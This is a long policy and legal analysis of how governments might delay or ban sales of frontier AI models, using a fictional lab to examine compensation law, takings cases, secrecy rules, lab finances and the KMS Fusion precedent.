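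Suppose Fenwick lends its model to a national laboratory and together they find such a material. The ownership policy would affect who could license the material, and the trade secret policy would affect whether Fenwick's researchers could publish how the model found it. Fenwick could still sell the model to others unless it agreed to a separate restriction.

The government can already get early access to some models through Executive Order 14409 and Anthropic's commitments after the Fable 5 shutdown. A state that can get a head start this way has little reason to buy one, even though with a purchase the lab would be paid and the head start would have an end date.

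### A clause that Fenwick could sign

By February, Fenwick's tests have shown what the model can do, and it has no known rival. The agency could buy sole use of one named version for 60 days, run on computers the agency can inspect. Fenwick would remain free to sell any version that failed an agreed test of attack skills. Payments would stop if another developer sold a model that passed the test, much as NIMA could leave its contract when a second satellite was about to enter service.

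This clause would probably hold because there is only one supplier, the period is short, and the test determines what the agency has bought. A public launch would be an obvious breach, though the agency might miss an undisclosed sale through other computers.

A two-year clause over Fenwick's "most capable model" would be much weaker. Rivals would probably catch up within months, and Fenwick would replace its best model several times. The two sides would have to argue about each new version, which would also be better at the ordinary programming customers pay for. An offer like Amazon's would give Fenwick a strong reason to renegotiate. The agency could refuse, but it would gain little from exclusive rights to a lab that could no longer afford to train a competitive model.

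The state may also break the bargain by asking for more than it bought. Militarnyi reports that the blackout of pictures from the Middle East covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as the areas where American troops were stationed. American courts are reluctant to read a government contract as a promise not to regulate, so Fenwick could sell the government a 60-day head start and still receive an export-control order on the 61st day. Fenwick could ask for a fee for every extra week of delay, whatever legal power officials used to impose it, so that they would have to decide whether each week was worth the money.

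## Would compensation make the lab and its investors whole?

A weekly fee for delay works only if the state agrees to pay it. If officials order Fenwick, the fictional lab, to hold back its model, the company needs a law that entitles it to money. The United States has a statute that compensates inventors for secrecy, a separate system for nuclear patents, and a constitutional rule against taking property without payment. Under all three, an owner is much more likely to be paid if the government uses the property than if it only keeps the property off the market.

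### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended to peacetime a system that Congress had created for the world wars. Suppose Fenwick applies for a patent on a cheaper way to train models. The application would go through these steps:

1. Patent Office staff check whether the application could affect national security. If it could, they show it to a defense agency.
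2. If the agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order.
3. The order lasts a year. The Patent Office must renew it each year if the agency says that the need continues.
4. The Patent Office goes on examining the application. Once only the order stands in the way of a patent, Fenwick can claim compensation from the agency.
5. The agency can settle the whole claim. If the two sides don't agree, it can pay up to 75% of the amount it considers just.
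6. Fenwick can sue for the rest.

Fenwick could also skip the agency and sue once the order has ended and the patent has issued. Title 35 of the U.S. Code gives it six years from the patent's issue date.

Inventors may not anticipate a secrecy order, because the list of sensitive subjects is secret. Nestor (2026) reports in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the 1971 list, the most recent one the public can read, included solar cells and inflatable boats.

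The 75% applies to the agency's own estimate. If the agency puts the damage at $100 million and Fenwick puts it at $400 million, the first payment is at most $75 million, and Fenwick has to win the other $325 million in court. Maune (2012) objects in *Patent Secrecy Orders* that the agency that wanted the secrecy also sets the compensation, and that an inventor may have to sue even for the last quarter of what the agency admits it owes.

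At the end of fiscal year 2025, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, 72 more than a year earlier, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video by a patent attorney (Hansen, 2026). Eighteen of that year's new orders covered private inventors' work in which the government had no stake. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 21, 29, 1, 25 and 0 such orders in the previous five years. There were none in 2024 even though new orders of all kinds nearly tripled that year, from 125 to 356.

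The Act covers only people who apply for patents. A lab that keeps its weights and training methods as trade secrets doesn't go through the screening, so it risks no secrecy order but also has no right to payment under the Act. The law is still a useful guide, because Congress might copy it for AI and because inventors have struggled for decades to collect compensation under it.

### Proving a loss that secrecy caused

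James Constant, a radar specialist in California, invented a way to identify moving vehicles by reading coded labels with radar, and applied for a patent in September 1969. In May 1970 the government put the application under a secrecy order that lasted 15 months, although the type of radar he used was no longer classified. Constant said the order kept him from showing the system to lenders and customers while large companies took over the market.

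The government replied that it owed nothing, because the order had ended before it could delay the patent. In 1980 Judge Davis rejected this argument and sent the case to trial. He found that Congress meant to compensate any inventor who could prove a loss from a secrecy order, even where the Constitution would not require payment. But he also found that Congress expected "real concrete evidence of damage" rather than speculation.

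Constant was the only witness at the trial. In *Constant v. United States*, Judge Seto found other explanations for nearly all his setbacks. Two banks had refused him loans without mentioning the order, one of them four days after he sent it his business plan. He had no contracts and no working prototype. His best evidence was that an association of railroads cited the order when it returned his proposal. But the railroads had already chosen a competing system, and 92% of the freight cars in a July 1971 sample carried that system's labels. Seto dismissed the case in 1982, and Constant could not recover even what he had spent getting the order lifted.

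The outcome seems fair on these facts, but the standard is hard on anyone whose product has never been on sale. To prove lost customers, an inventor has to identify people who wanted to buy, but the secrecy order forbids describing the invention to them. Wheeler (2012), in *Linick v. USA*, reports that James Linick, who worked on guided munitions, asked for $2.5 million over three secrecy orders. The Army left the claim unanswered for nearly three years. Locke (2019), in *The Invention Secrecy Act*, reports that Linick lost because he could show neither actual damage nor a link between it and the orders.

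Large companies have also had trouble getting compensation. Honeywell applied for a patent on night vision goggles in 1985, and the Navy had the application kept under a secrecy order until 2000. When the Patent Office rejected a later application, Honeywell blamed the delay. Courthouse News reports that Honeywell's claim failed because the later application did not build on the original, so the company could not connect its loss to the order.

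Few inventors claim compensation. From 1945 to 1979, the Defense Department received 29 claims and paid something on nine, according to Maune. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014 over a secrecy order. The Air Force settled in December 2015 for $63,000, as the Federation of American Scientists records, so no judge decided what the invention was worth. The Damnjanovics had also argued that the order violated their freedom of speech by stopping them from talking to potential customers. The court would not hear that argument because the order had already ended and there was no ongoing injury to stop. Nestor calls this a Catch-22, since an inventor whose order is still in force risks prison by disclosing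 the invention.

A frontier lab would have far better evidence than Constant had, because it has paying customers, published prices and a sales record for its previous model. But its largest loss would be expected sales of a model nobody has bought yet, and a court could easily call those sales speculative.

### Payment for use

Inventors have had more success when the government used their work. Farrand Optical developed a bombsight during the Second World War and asked for compensation in 1949. Five years later the Defense Department offered $30,000, which the company refused as "grossly inadequate". A federal district court then held that the government owed the company royalties for using the sight, according to Maune. A royalty is easier to calculate than a lost market, because the court can count what the government bought or built. The government owes nothing, however, if its own engineers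 developed the same invention independently of the patent application.

Congress created a special compensation system for nuclear inventions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cancelled patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making their fuel, but let the owners seek payment through a Patent Compensation Board. Under the 1954 Act, the government considers how useful, new and important an invention is, and may consider what it cost to develop. An owner therefore doesn't have to prove lost sales, which would be impossible for a product that nobody may sell.

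The best-known award went to the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues, who discovered in Rome in 1934 that slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at causing nuclear reactions. The reactors that made plutonium for the bomb depended on this discovery. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for their patent, about 0.015% of the Manhattan Project's cost of about $2 billion. The patent had been public since 1940, so the award did not compensate them for keeping it secret.

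If the government used Fenwick's model while keeping it off the market, a royalty would be easy to calculate but probably small. Anthropic charged its partners $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. At that price, an agency that generated a trillion tokens would owe $125 million, far less than a leading model can earn in six months.

Nuclear law also requires the government to compensate the owner when it passes Restricted Data from a private patent application to another country. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent application disclosures*, an owner who thinks the amount is too low gets 75% of it immediately and can sue for more. For ordinary secrecy orders, 75% is only the maximum for this initial payment. Maune would apply the nuclear standards to all secret patents and have a new board decide the valuation instead of the agency that asked for the order.

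### When a restriction counts as a taking

A lab without a patent application would have to rely on the constitutional rule in the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the rule protects trade secrets as property. Monsanto had given a federal agency test data on its pesticides, and the law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep it from others, so disclosure destroys its value. But Monsanto had a claim only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. It had no good reason to expect secrecy for the rest.

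Model weights fit this description well, since a lab guards them and they would lose much of their value if competitors had them. But a ban on sales leaves the secret intact. *Monsanto* would help Fenwick most if officials gave a copy of the weights to a defense contractor or an allied government. Fenwick's claim would also depend on what officials had promised when it handed over the copy. Executive Order 14409 provides for terms on confidentiality and intellectual property, and the claim would be stronger if officials broke them.

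Courts have usually awarded nothing when the government only restricted what an owner could sell. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government suspended a company's permits to import semi-automatic rifles after the company had signed contracts with its foreign supplier. An appeals court ruled that the company had no property right in selling the rifles in the United States, because that business had always depended on the government's permission. The reasoning applies at least as well to exports, which the government can also forbid.

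Allied-General Nuclear Services lost in a similar way. It had built a plant in South Carolina to reprocess spent reactor fuel before President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in 1977, fearing it would spread material for nuclear bombs. An appeals court held in 1988 that the government owed the owners nothing, because nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. A lab whose model can attack power grids would face the same argument.

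It is even harder to show that a temporary restriction is a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while planners studied how to protect the lake. The Supreme Court held that this was not automatically a taking and that courts must weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The Court reasoned in part that land regains its value once a ban ends. A frontier model doesn't, because rivals overtake it in the meantime, and this is probably a lab's best argument. Fenwick would still have to persuade a judge that a six-month restriction can harm a model more than the 32-month ban harmed a building plot.

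The government is more likely to owe compensation if it takes over a business than if it only restricts one. During the Second World War it ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more useful mines. The Supreme Court later awarded the owners nothing, because the government had never possessed or used the mines. The government also took over coal mines during the war to prevent a strike, and the Court ruled that a coal company whose mine the government had run was entitled to compensation. Fenwick would be in a similar position to the gold mine owners if officials forbade it to sell its model, and to the coal company if they took over its computers and ran the model themselves, though it might lose the same sales in both cases. A government that wants to avoid paying compensation therefore has a reason to prefer a ban.

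The government normally pays only for the property it takes, not for the owner's other losses, but a takeover can entitle the owner to payment for lost customers. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for most of the war, and the laundry's customers had to go elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the damage to its customer base because the Army had in effect taken the whole business.

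If Congress extended the Invention Secrecy Act to models, labs might lose the ability to seek compensation through a constitutional claim. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* interprets a 1994 appeals ruling to mean that a claim under the Act is the only remedy for a secrecy order. Locke notes that a court has also held that issuing a secrecy order is not in itself a taking.

### No known claim over the June 2026 suspension

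Nobody appears to have sought compensation for the 19 days in June 2026 when Fable 5 was off the market. Anthropic could still do so, because an owner normally has six years to bring a takings claim.

Anthropic would have a difficult case. The order was an export control, so the government would cite decisions like *Mitchell Arms*. The order also left Americans free to use the models, so the government could argue that Anthropic caused its own domestic losses by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic would reply that 90 minutes' notice left it no other choice. The amount of its losses would also be hard to prove, because it had only three days of sales before the shutdown and many customers presumably used its older models while they waited.

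The company also had a good reason not to sue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had kept the power to bring the restrictions back, and a second shutdown could easily cost more than the first. Anthropic's customers lost work as well, but they would have an even weaker claim, because the order applied to their supplier, not to them.

### When the evidence is a state secret

A lab with a strong claim might never get a court to decide it. In 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for the Navy at a fixed price. They fell behind, and in 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies sued, saying the delays were partly the Navy's fault because it had not shared what it knew about stealth technology. They also claimed about $1.2 billion more.

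A court would have had to examine military secrets to test that defense. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that neither side could win and left both where they had stood on the day the companies sued. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but got none of the further money they wanted. The dispute ended in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, when the companies agreed to give the Navy $400 million in aircraft and other credits.

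The rule favors whoever already has the money. General Dynamics and its partner had been paid as the work went on, so the deadlock suited them fairly well. Fenwick, with its sales blocked and no payment yet, would, like the Navy, be the party without the money. A lab that joins a secret program should therefore ask to be paid in advance or in monthly installments rather than count on a lawsuit at the end.

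The ruling concerned a contract, and a court might treat a claim over seized property differently. Judges can also hold closed hearings. In 1958 an appeals court allowed a secret trial over an invention still under a secrecy order, as long as the trial posed no serious risk of revealing military secrets. But Nestor explains that courts must dismiss a case whose very subject is a state secret. Fenwick could probably prove its lost sales without revealing anything sensitive. It would have much more trouble disputing the National Security Agency's finding that its model was dangerous, because the test behind that finding is classified.

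### A $10 billion model held back for six months

Suppose that Fenwick's model would earn $10 billion, after running costs, in one year on sale. It would earn $6 billion in the first six months, while it was the best available, and $4 billion in the next six. The state forbids all sales for the first six months. By the time Fenwick can launch, its rivals have improved, and the model earns only $3 billion before it becomes obsolete. Customers who would have switched to it spend an extra $1 billion on Fenwick's older model during the wait. Fenwick's direct loss is

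$10 billion – $3 billion – $1 billion = $6 billion

Assume also that Fenwick can prove $1.5 billion of this from contracts that customers signed and then cancelled. A company buying the model at the start of the year would have paid 70 cents for each dollar it expected the model to earn, because the model might earn less.

| Rule | Calculation | Payment | Share of the direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
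| Proven lost profit | Cancelled contracts only | $1.5 billion | 25% |
| First payment of 75% | 75% of $1.5 billion | $1.125 billion, with $375 million still to claim | 19% |
| Fair market value | 70% of ($10 billion – $3 billion) | $4.9 billion | 82% |
| No taking | None | $0 | 0% |

The first two rows follow the approach of the Invention Secrecy Act. If the agency accepted Fenwick's full $6 billion estimate, its first payment could reach $4.5 billion, but it would have little reason to accept that figure. The fair market value row treats the ban as a temporary taking, with compensation for the drop in the model's price. It excludes the extra $1 billion from the older model because a buyer of the new model would not have received that money. The last row is the most likely result for a plain ban on sales.

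None of these payments covers customers who sign with a rival during the wait and never come back. A bank that rebuilds its software around another lab's model may stay with that lab for years. The cancelled contracts show what the bank would have paid in the first six months, but not what it would have spent on Fenwick's later models. Fair market value also excludes that later spending, because a buyer of this model alone would not have owned its successors. *Kimball Laundry* might help, but only if the state had taken over the business.

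Late compensation also does little to fund the next model. If Fenwick wins the full $4.9 billion after five years, with interest at 4% a year, it receives about $6 billion. But to investors who expect a return of 20% a year, that sum is worth only about $2.4 billion on the day the ban begins. Fenwick would have needed the money within months to book computing power, and might be several model generations behind by the time it arrived.

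Staff lose in ways that no court would measure. Researchers who hold shares see their value fall, and those who wanted to publish may leave for a lab that can launch its work. Any compensation goes to Fenwick, which might spend part of it on keeping staff but can't use it to recover a team that a competitor has already hired.

Lost share value is the hardest loss to compensate. Suppose investors valued Fenwick at $100 billion before the ban and $85 billion after it. The $15 billion fall already includes the $6 billion in lost earnings, so a court that awarded both would compensate the same loss twice. The other $9 billion reflects lost customers, a weaker next model and the fear of another ban. A payment for one ban would not remove that fear. It would also reach shareholders unevenly, because someone who sold in the second month would still bear the loss, while the buyer would gain when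 Fenwick was paid.

### What the size of the payment encourages

If a state paid for the full loss, including lost customers and any fall in the share price, that would change what labs build. A lab certain of full payment would earn as much from a model too dangerous to sell as from one that customers liked, without having to serve customers. It would have less reason to train a model to refuse to help with attacks, and it would gain by exaggerating both the danger and the sales forecast. The same problem arises with land, where an owner sure of full compensation may keep building in the path of a planned highway.

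Low compensation discourages labs from telling the state what they have found. Suppose Fenwick believes reporting its model's hacking skill would raise the chance of a six-month ban from 10% to 50%. If compensation covers a quarter of the $6 billion loss, a ban costs Fenwick $4.5 billion, so reporting has an expected cost of $1.8 billion. If compensation covers 82%, the expected cost falls to about $440 million. Fenwick may report anyway, out of concern for the public or fear of what officials would do if they found out later. But Executive Order 14409 depends on labs coming forward voluntarily, and a smaller lab close to bankruptcy might say nothing.

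Maune warns of the same effect among inventors, who may keep their work as a trade secret if they expect poor compensation for a secrecy order. Neither the Patent Office nor the public would then see the invention. Frontier labs already keep their weights and many of their methods secret, so losing their patent applications would hurt the government less than losing their early warnings about new models.

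Payment based on cost, which the nuclear standards allow officials to consider, would avoid some of these problems. If Fenwick spent $4 billion on training and the ban used up half the model's commercial life, the state could pay $2 billion plus a modest return. Fenwick could prove its spending with invoices and would gain nothing by inflating its sales forecast. It would still lose about $4 billion, so it would not want a ban, but it would have less to fear from one than under the proven-profit rule. However, a lab that spent wastefully would receive more than one that built an equally good model cheaply.

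## Who would pay for frontier AI if the state stopped the sales?

Compensation for one delayed model would be a single payment, but a frontier lab has to pay for computing power every month. If a state stopped the sales for good, somebody else would have to pay those bills. Anthropic had to publish the size of its bills in October 2026, when it prepared to go public.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

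Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a share prospectus, on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue has grown very fast, but its spending commitments are far larger.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2023 | $41 million |
| Revenue in 2024 | $386 million |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue from January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion |
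| Cash and short-term investments | $122 billion |
| Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing | $895 billion |

The yearly figures come from IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), and the cash from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the cash at $131 billion. The commitments, which run over about two decades, come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Some other totals are lower because they leave out leased chips or the latest contracts.

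Anthropic cannot easily shrink these bills if its revenue falls. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic must pay about 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the computers. Its customers have promised much less. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, and it owed about 41 times that amount for computing it could not cancel.

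The known government contracts are tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in the $200 million ceiling of its defense contract in about 26 hours. The Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling in 2025, and all four together would equal just over four days of Anthropic's revenue. Secret contracts may be larger, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they pay for much of the company.

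A lab can also lose government money quickly. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could absorb the loss because it had thousands of other customers. A lab that sold only to the state would have lost most of its income within four months.

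### What a public budget could replace

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of US economic output at their peak. The US economy now produces about $31 trillion a year, so the same share would be about $125 billion.

| Yearly spending | Amount | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's costs at the third-quarter rate | $62 billion | 0.2% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $125 billion | 0.4% |
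| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 | $740 billion | 2.4% |
| US defense budget | About $1 trillion | 3.2% |

The capital spending figure is the sum of the upper ends of company plans that Fortune reported in October. It includes data centers worldwide and a lot of ordinary cloud computing, so a state that wanted only frontier models would not have to replace all of that spending.

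The estimate for Anthropic starts from its third quarter, when the company took in $17.0 billion and had an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting a $2 billion non-cash charge for donated shares and other gifts leaves $15.5 billion, or $62 billion a year. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, which would fall if sales stopped.

Congress could afford one lab of this size, since $62 billion a year is about 6% of the defense budget. Funding only the research would cost much less. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $19 billion a year. Three labs as large as Anthropic would cost about $186 billion a year, 1.5 times as much as Apollo at its peak. The United States has spent a larger share of its output than that on defense for decades.

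The growth would be harder to replace. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and investors judged the company by where that growth might lead. They put in $65 billion in late May and bought a record $81.3 billion of shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In six months, one lab attracted more money than Apollo would have cost in its most expensive year. No appropriations committee moves that fast, though some of the November money went to existing shareholders who sold.

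Congress also normally votes on spending one year at a time, while some of Anthropic's commitments run for decades. Congress can fund ships and aircraft over several years, and could do the same for computing power. But a lab funded only by the government would have to reserve computers before it knew whether the next Congress would pay for them, and a government shutdown could interrupt training.

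A public budget would also have to replace what customers get. A bank that pays Anthropic to write software gets that software. If taxpayers fund the same lab to work in secret, the bank doesn't get it, so the cost to the country is larger than the cost to the Treasury. Customers also show a lab where its model fails. Government users could do some of that, but there are fewer of them and they do different work.

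Buying the company would be harder still. Anthropic was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and at roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Even the lower figure is one and a half times the yearly defense budget. The state would also take on the company's computing contracts. If it let the lab break them, the loss would fall on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to which Anthropic had promised at least $390 billion.

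Some labs could fund frontier AI without AI sales or state money. Google spends up to 15% of its revenue on research and development, while Anthropic spends almost all of its revenue, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Google could use its advertising revenue to pay for a model it was not allowed to sell. A sales ban that applied equally to all labs would therefore weaken the independent ones first, and might leave the state dealing with a few very large companies.

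### What investors are told about the government

Anthropic's prospectus includes lengthy warnings to investors about US government actions, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. The company describes the February order to federal agencies, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the June export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It says it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February events, and that measures like the June ones could happen again.

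According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company also fears that officials could enforce rules against it but not its rivals, or treat it worse when awarding contracts and visas. It also lists the White House's framework for testing models before release as a risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing and highlights possible nationalization among them.

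These warnings should be discounted somewhat. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because it is harder to sue them over a risk they have disclosed. But these warnings are more credible than most, because there was a week in which the government took the company's best product off the market.

The reports on the prospectus give no figure for what the June suspension cost. The quarterly accounts offer a rough check, because all 19 days without Fable 5 fell around the end of the second quarter. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, so the suspension did not stop the company's growth. It could still have cost a good deal, since nobody knows what Fable 5 would have earned, and some customers may have signed with a rival, which would have reduced revenue in the third quarter instead. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly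 to computing power rented at short notice and to the charge for donations.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated the ban's effect while the models were still off. The central estimate of Anthropic's value rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, because of an unrelated share sale by SpaceX. The pessimistic end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the estimated chance of an Anthropic share sale by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. After the government lifted the order, the pessimistic figure recovered to about $720 billion.

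The forecast's reasoning is sensible, although the forecast is one forecaster's estimate rather than a market price, and investors eventually paid more than its central estimate. The order had little effect on expected revenue because Anthropic's other models, which brought in most of the money, stayed on sale. It mainly added a small chance of a much worse outcome. A state that withheld every new model would reduce expected revenue as well.

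### Secrets that may not go into a filing

A listed company has to publish its results every quarter and describe the main risks to its business, but Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bars it from including classified information in its filings. The company has to show the material to the responsible agency before filing. If it leaves something out, it files in its place a statement from the agency confirming that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. Rule 171 applies the same procedure to a prospectus like Anthropic's.

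Listed companies must normally keep accurate books and proper accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) of the same Act lifts this duty from people cooperating with the head of a national security agency, if the agency head has given them a specific written directive under presidential authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it, and the agency must send a yearly summary to the intelligence committees of Congress. With such a directive, a lab could disguise a secret project in its own accounts, though the section does not excuse lying to investors.

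Neither rule fits an informal request, such as a phone call in which an official asks Fenwick to hold back an unclassified model. Fenwick cannot rely on Rule 0-6 in that case, but it may not need to. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main antifraud rule over a half-truth, but not over silence alone. Fenwick could probably say nothing about the model, but it would take a risk if it told investors that routine testing had delayed the launch. It would have to be more careful in a prospectus, where the law also penalizes leaving out important facts that the rules require it to disclose.

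Investors buy shares in companies with secret products. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified program in its aircraft division, without identifying the program. Shareholders could accept this because the Pentagon was the customer and the loss appeared in the accounts. If a lab trained a model at its own expense and was not allowed to sell or mention it, the model would have no customer, and outsiders would see only the cost.

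Suppose Fenwick's public business is worth $80 billion, and a secret model would add $40 billion if the state later allowed its sale. Investors don't know whether Fenwick has such a model and put the chance at one in four, so they value the company at $90 billion. If Fenwick does have one, the company is worth $120 billion. When it sells $9 billion of new shares at the market price, the buyers get about 9% of a company worth $129 billion, a stake of $11.7 billion. The existing owners lose $2.7 billion because they could not disclose the model.

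A lab with a valuable secret would therefore put off selling shares, while a lab without one would be happy to sell. Investors who understood this would pay less for shares in either. Employees who know about the secret model would have inside information, so they could not lawfully trade their shares based on it, possibly for years. That is a serious drawback for people who take much of their pay in shares.

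### KMS Fusion

A company once tried to develop laser fusion, a classified technology, with investors' money. In laser fusion, lasers squeeze a tiny pellet of heavy hydrogen until its atomic nuclei join and release energy. The hydrogen bomb relies on the same kind of reaction, so the Atomic Energy Commission kept the subject secret while its own laboratories worked on it.

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, went to a Soviet fusion conference in 1968 at the Commission's request and came back enthusiastic about lasers. According to Scienceline (2015), the Commission wasn't interested, so Brueckner got money from the Defense Department for theoretical studies. He recalled in an interview for the American Institute of Physics that a classified contract could not go to the university. Partly for that reason, he took the idea to KMS Industries, a Michigan company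 run by the physicist and entrepreneur Keeve "Kip" Siegel, where he was already a consultant.

In October 1969 Brueckner told the government about promising new results. The Commission's director of classification advised KMS to apply for patents to protect its position, and it did. But Commission headquarters was still reluctant to let the work go on, and KMS needed its approval, even though the money was private, because the work was Restricted Data.

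The company accepted terms that were poor for its investors. It had to pay for everything, could continue only with the Commission's approval and under the secrecy rules, and had no promise that the government would buy the result. In return, it was allowed to compete with government laboratories that knew much more about the subject than they were allowed to share.

KMS nevertheless achieved laser fusion first. According to GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, the company compressed its first pellets in July 1973. On May 1, 1974, it produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, a sign that nuclei had fused. Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) was more cautious, and wrote of neutrons the group "believe to be thermonuclear". The government's Livermore laboratory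 did a similar experiment that December. LLNL's *The first inertial confinement fusion experiment in 1974*, the laboratory's own history, accepts that KMS was a few months ahead.

The success gave KMS nothing to sell, since a power station was decades away. The output was tiny, far below what the company had predicted and about what the government laboratories had expected, so officials took it as evidence that the government's designs were better. GAO reports that private money had paid for all the work up to the experiment. Shortly afterward, the company sent the Commission the first of a series of requests for federal funds.

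Negotiations began in October 1974 and produced a contract worth $350,000 the following February. Siegel suffered a fatal stroke that March while testifying to Congress. Larger contracts followed in 1976 and 1977 for a new laser, experiments and the design of fuel pellets. GAO found that KMS had met all the requirements of these contracts and was especially good at making pellets. The company had set out to build a new source of energy, but it became a supplier to the government program it had competed with, and it closed in 1990.

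Secrecy contributed to KMS's shortage of money, but the company would have run short in an open field too, because laser fusion had no customers and still needs enormous sums. A frontier lab is in a much stronger position, with billions of dollars of sales each month. If the state stopped those sales, the lab would be roughly where KMS was in the summer of 1974, with an impressive result and a single possible customer. KMS had very little to bargain with because that customer, the government, also decided what was secret and ran the competing laboratories.

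### Earning from a model without selling it

Unlike KMS, which could not use its pellets to make better ones, an AI lab can use its model to build the next one. A model that never goes on sale might therefore still have some value to the lab.

Anthropic is already counting on this. It says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In the November amendment, the company adds that it may "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI.

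The question became practical within weeks. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but that the company might slow down or hold back.

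A lab could earn from such a model in several ways:

- It could do the same research for less money.
- It could train a better successor and sell that.
- It could sell what the model produces, such as a drug or a finished program, without selling access to the model.

Savings from using a model internally would not be enough to replace the lost sales. Anthropic spends about $19 billion a year on computing for research. If an internal model let it get 30% more research out of each dollar, the same work would cost about $4.5 billion less. Even if that computing were free, the saving would be less than a third of Anthropic's revenue, which is running at $68 billion a year.

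Selling what the model produces is more promising, and it would suit a state that wants to hide one of the model's abilities. A customer who buys a repaired program, for example, doesn't get the tool that found the flaws. But the lab would have to learn many new businesses, and a drug needs years of trials before it can be sold. The lab would also compete with the companies that now buy its models.

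A better successor model brings in money only if the lab may sell it. If the state withholds one model for a year and then lets the lab sell the next, internal use of the first could repay much of the loss, and the lab might even end up better off than it would have been otherwise. If the state also withholds the successor because it is more dangerous, the lab has built two models it can't sell. Faster research would make this worse, since each new model would cross the state's threshold sooner.

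Investors have been willing to wait for a lab with no product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion by April 2025 while saying it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. But $3 billion would cover Anthropic's costs for less than three weeks.

Anthropic's cash puts a rough upper limit on the wait. It had $122 billion before the share sale. Selling 801 million new shares at the offer price of $83 would have raised about $66 billion before fees, for a total of about $188 billion. The table is based on the assumptions that costs start at $62 billion a year and that older models lose a fifth of their revenue each quarter as rivals overtake them.

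| | Costs stay level | Costs double every year |
|---|---|---|
| No sales at all | About 3 years | About 2 years |
| Only older models on sale | About 4 years | Just over 2 years |

The second column is closer to how the industry has behaved. There, income from older models gives the lab only a few extra months, because rising costs soon far exceed that income.

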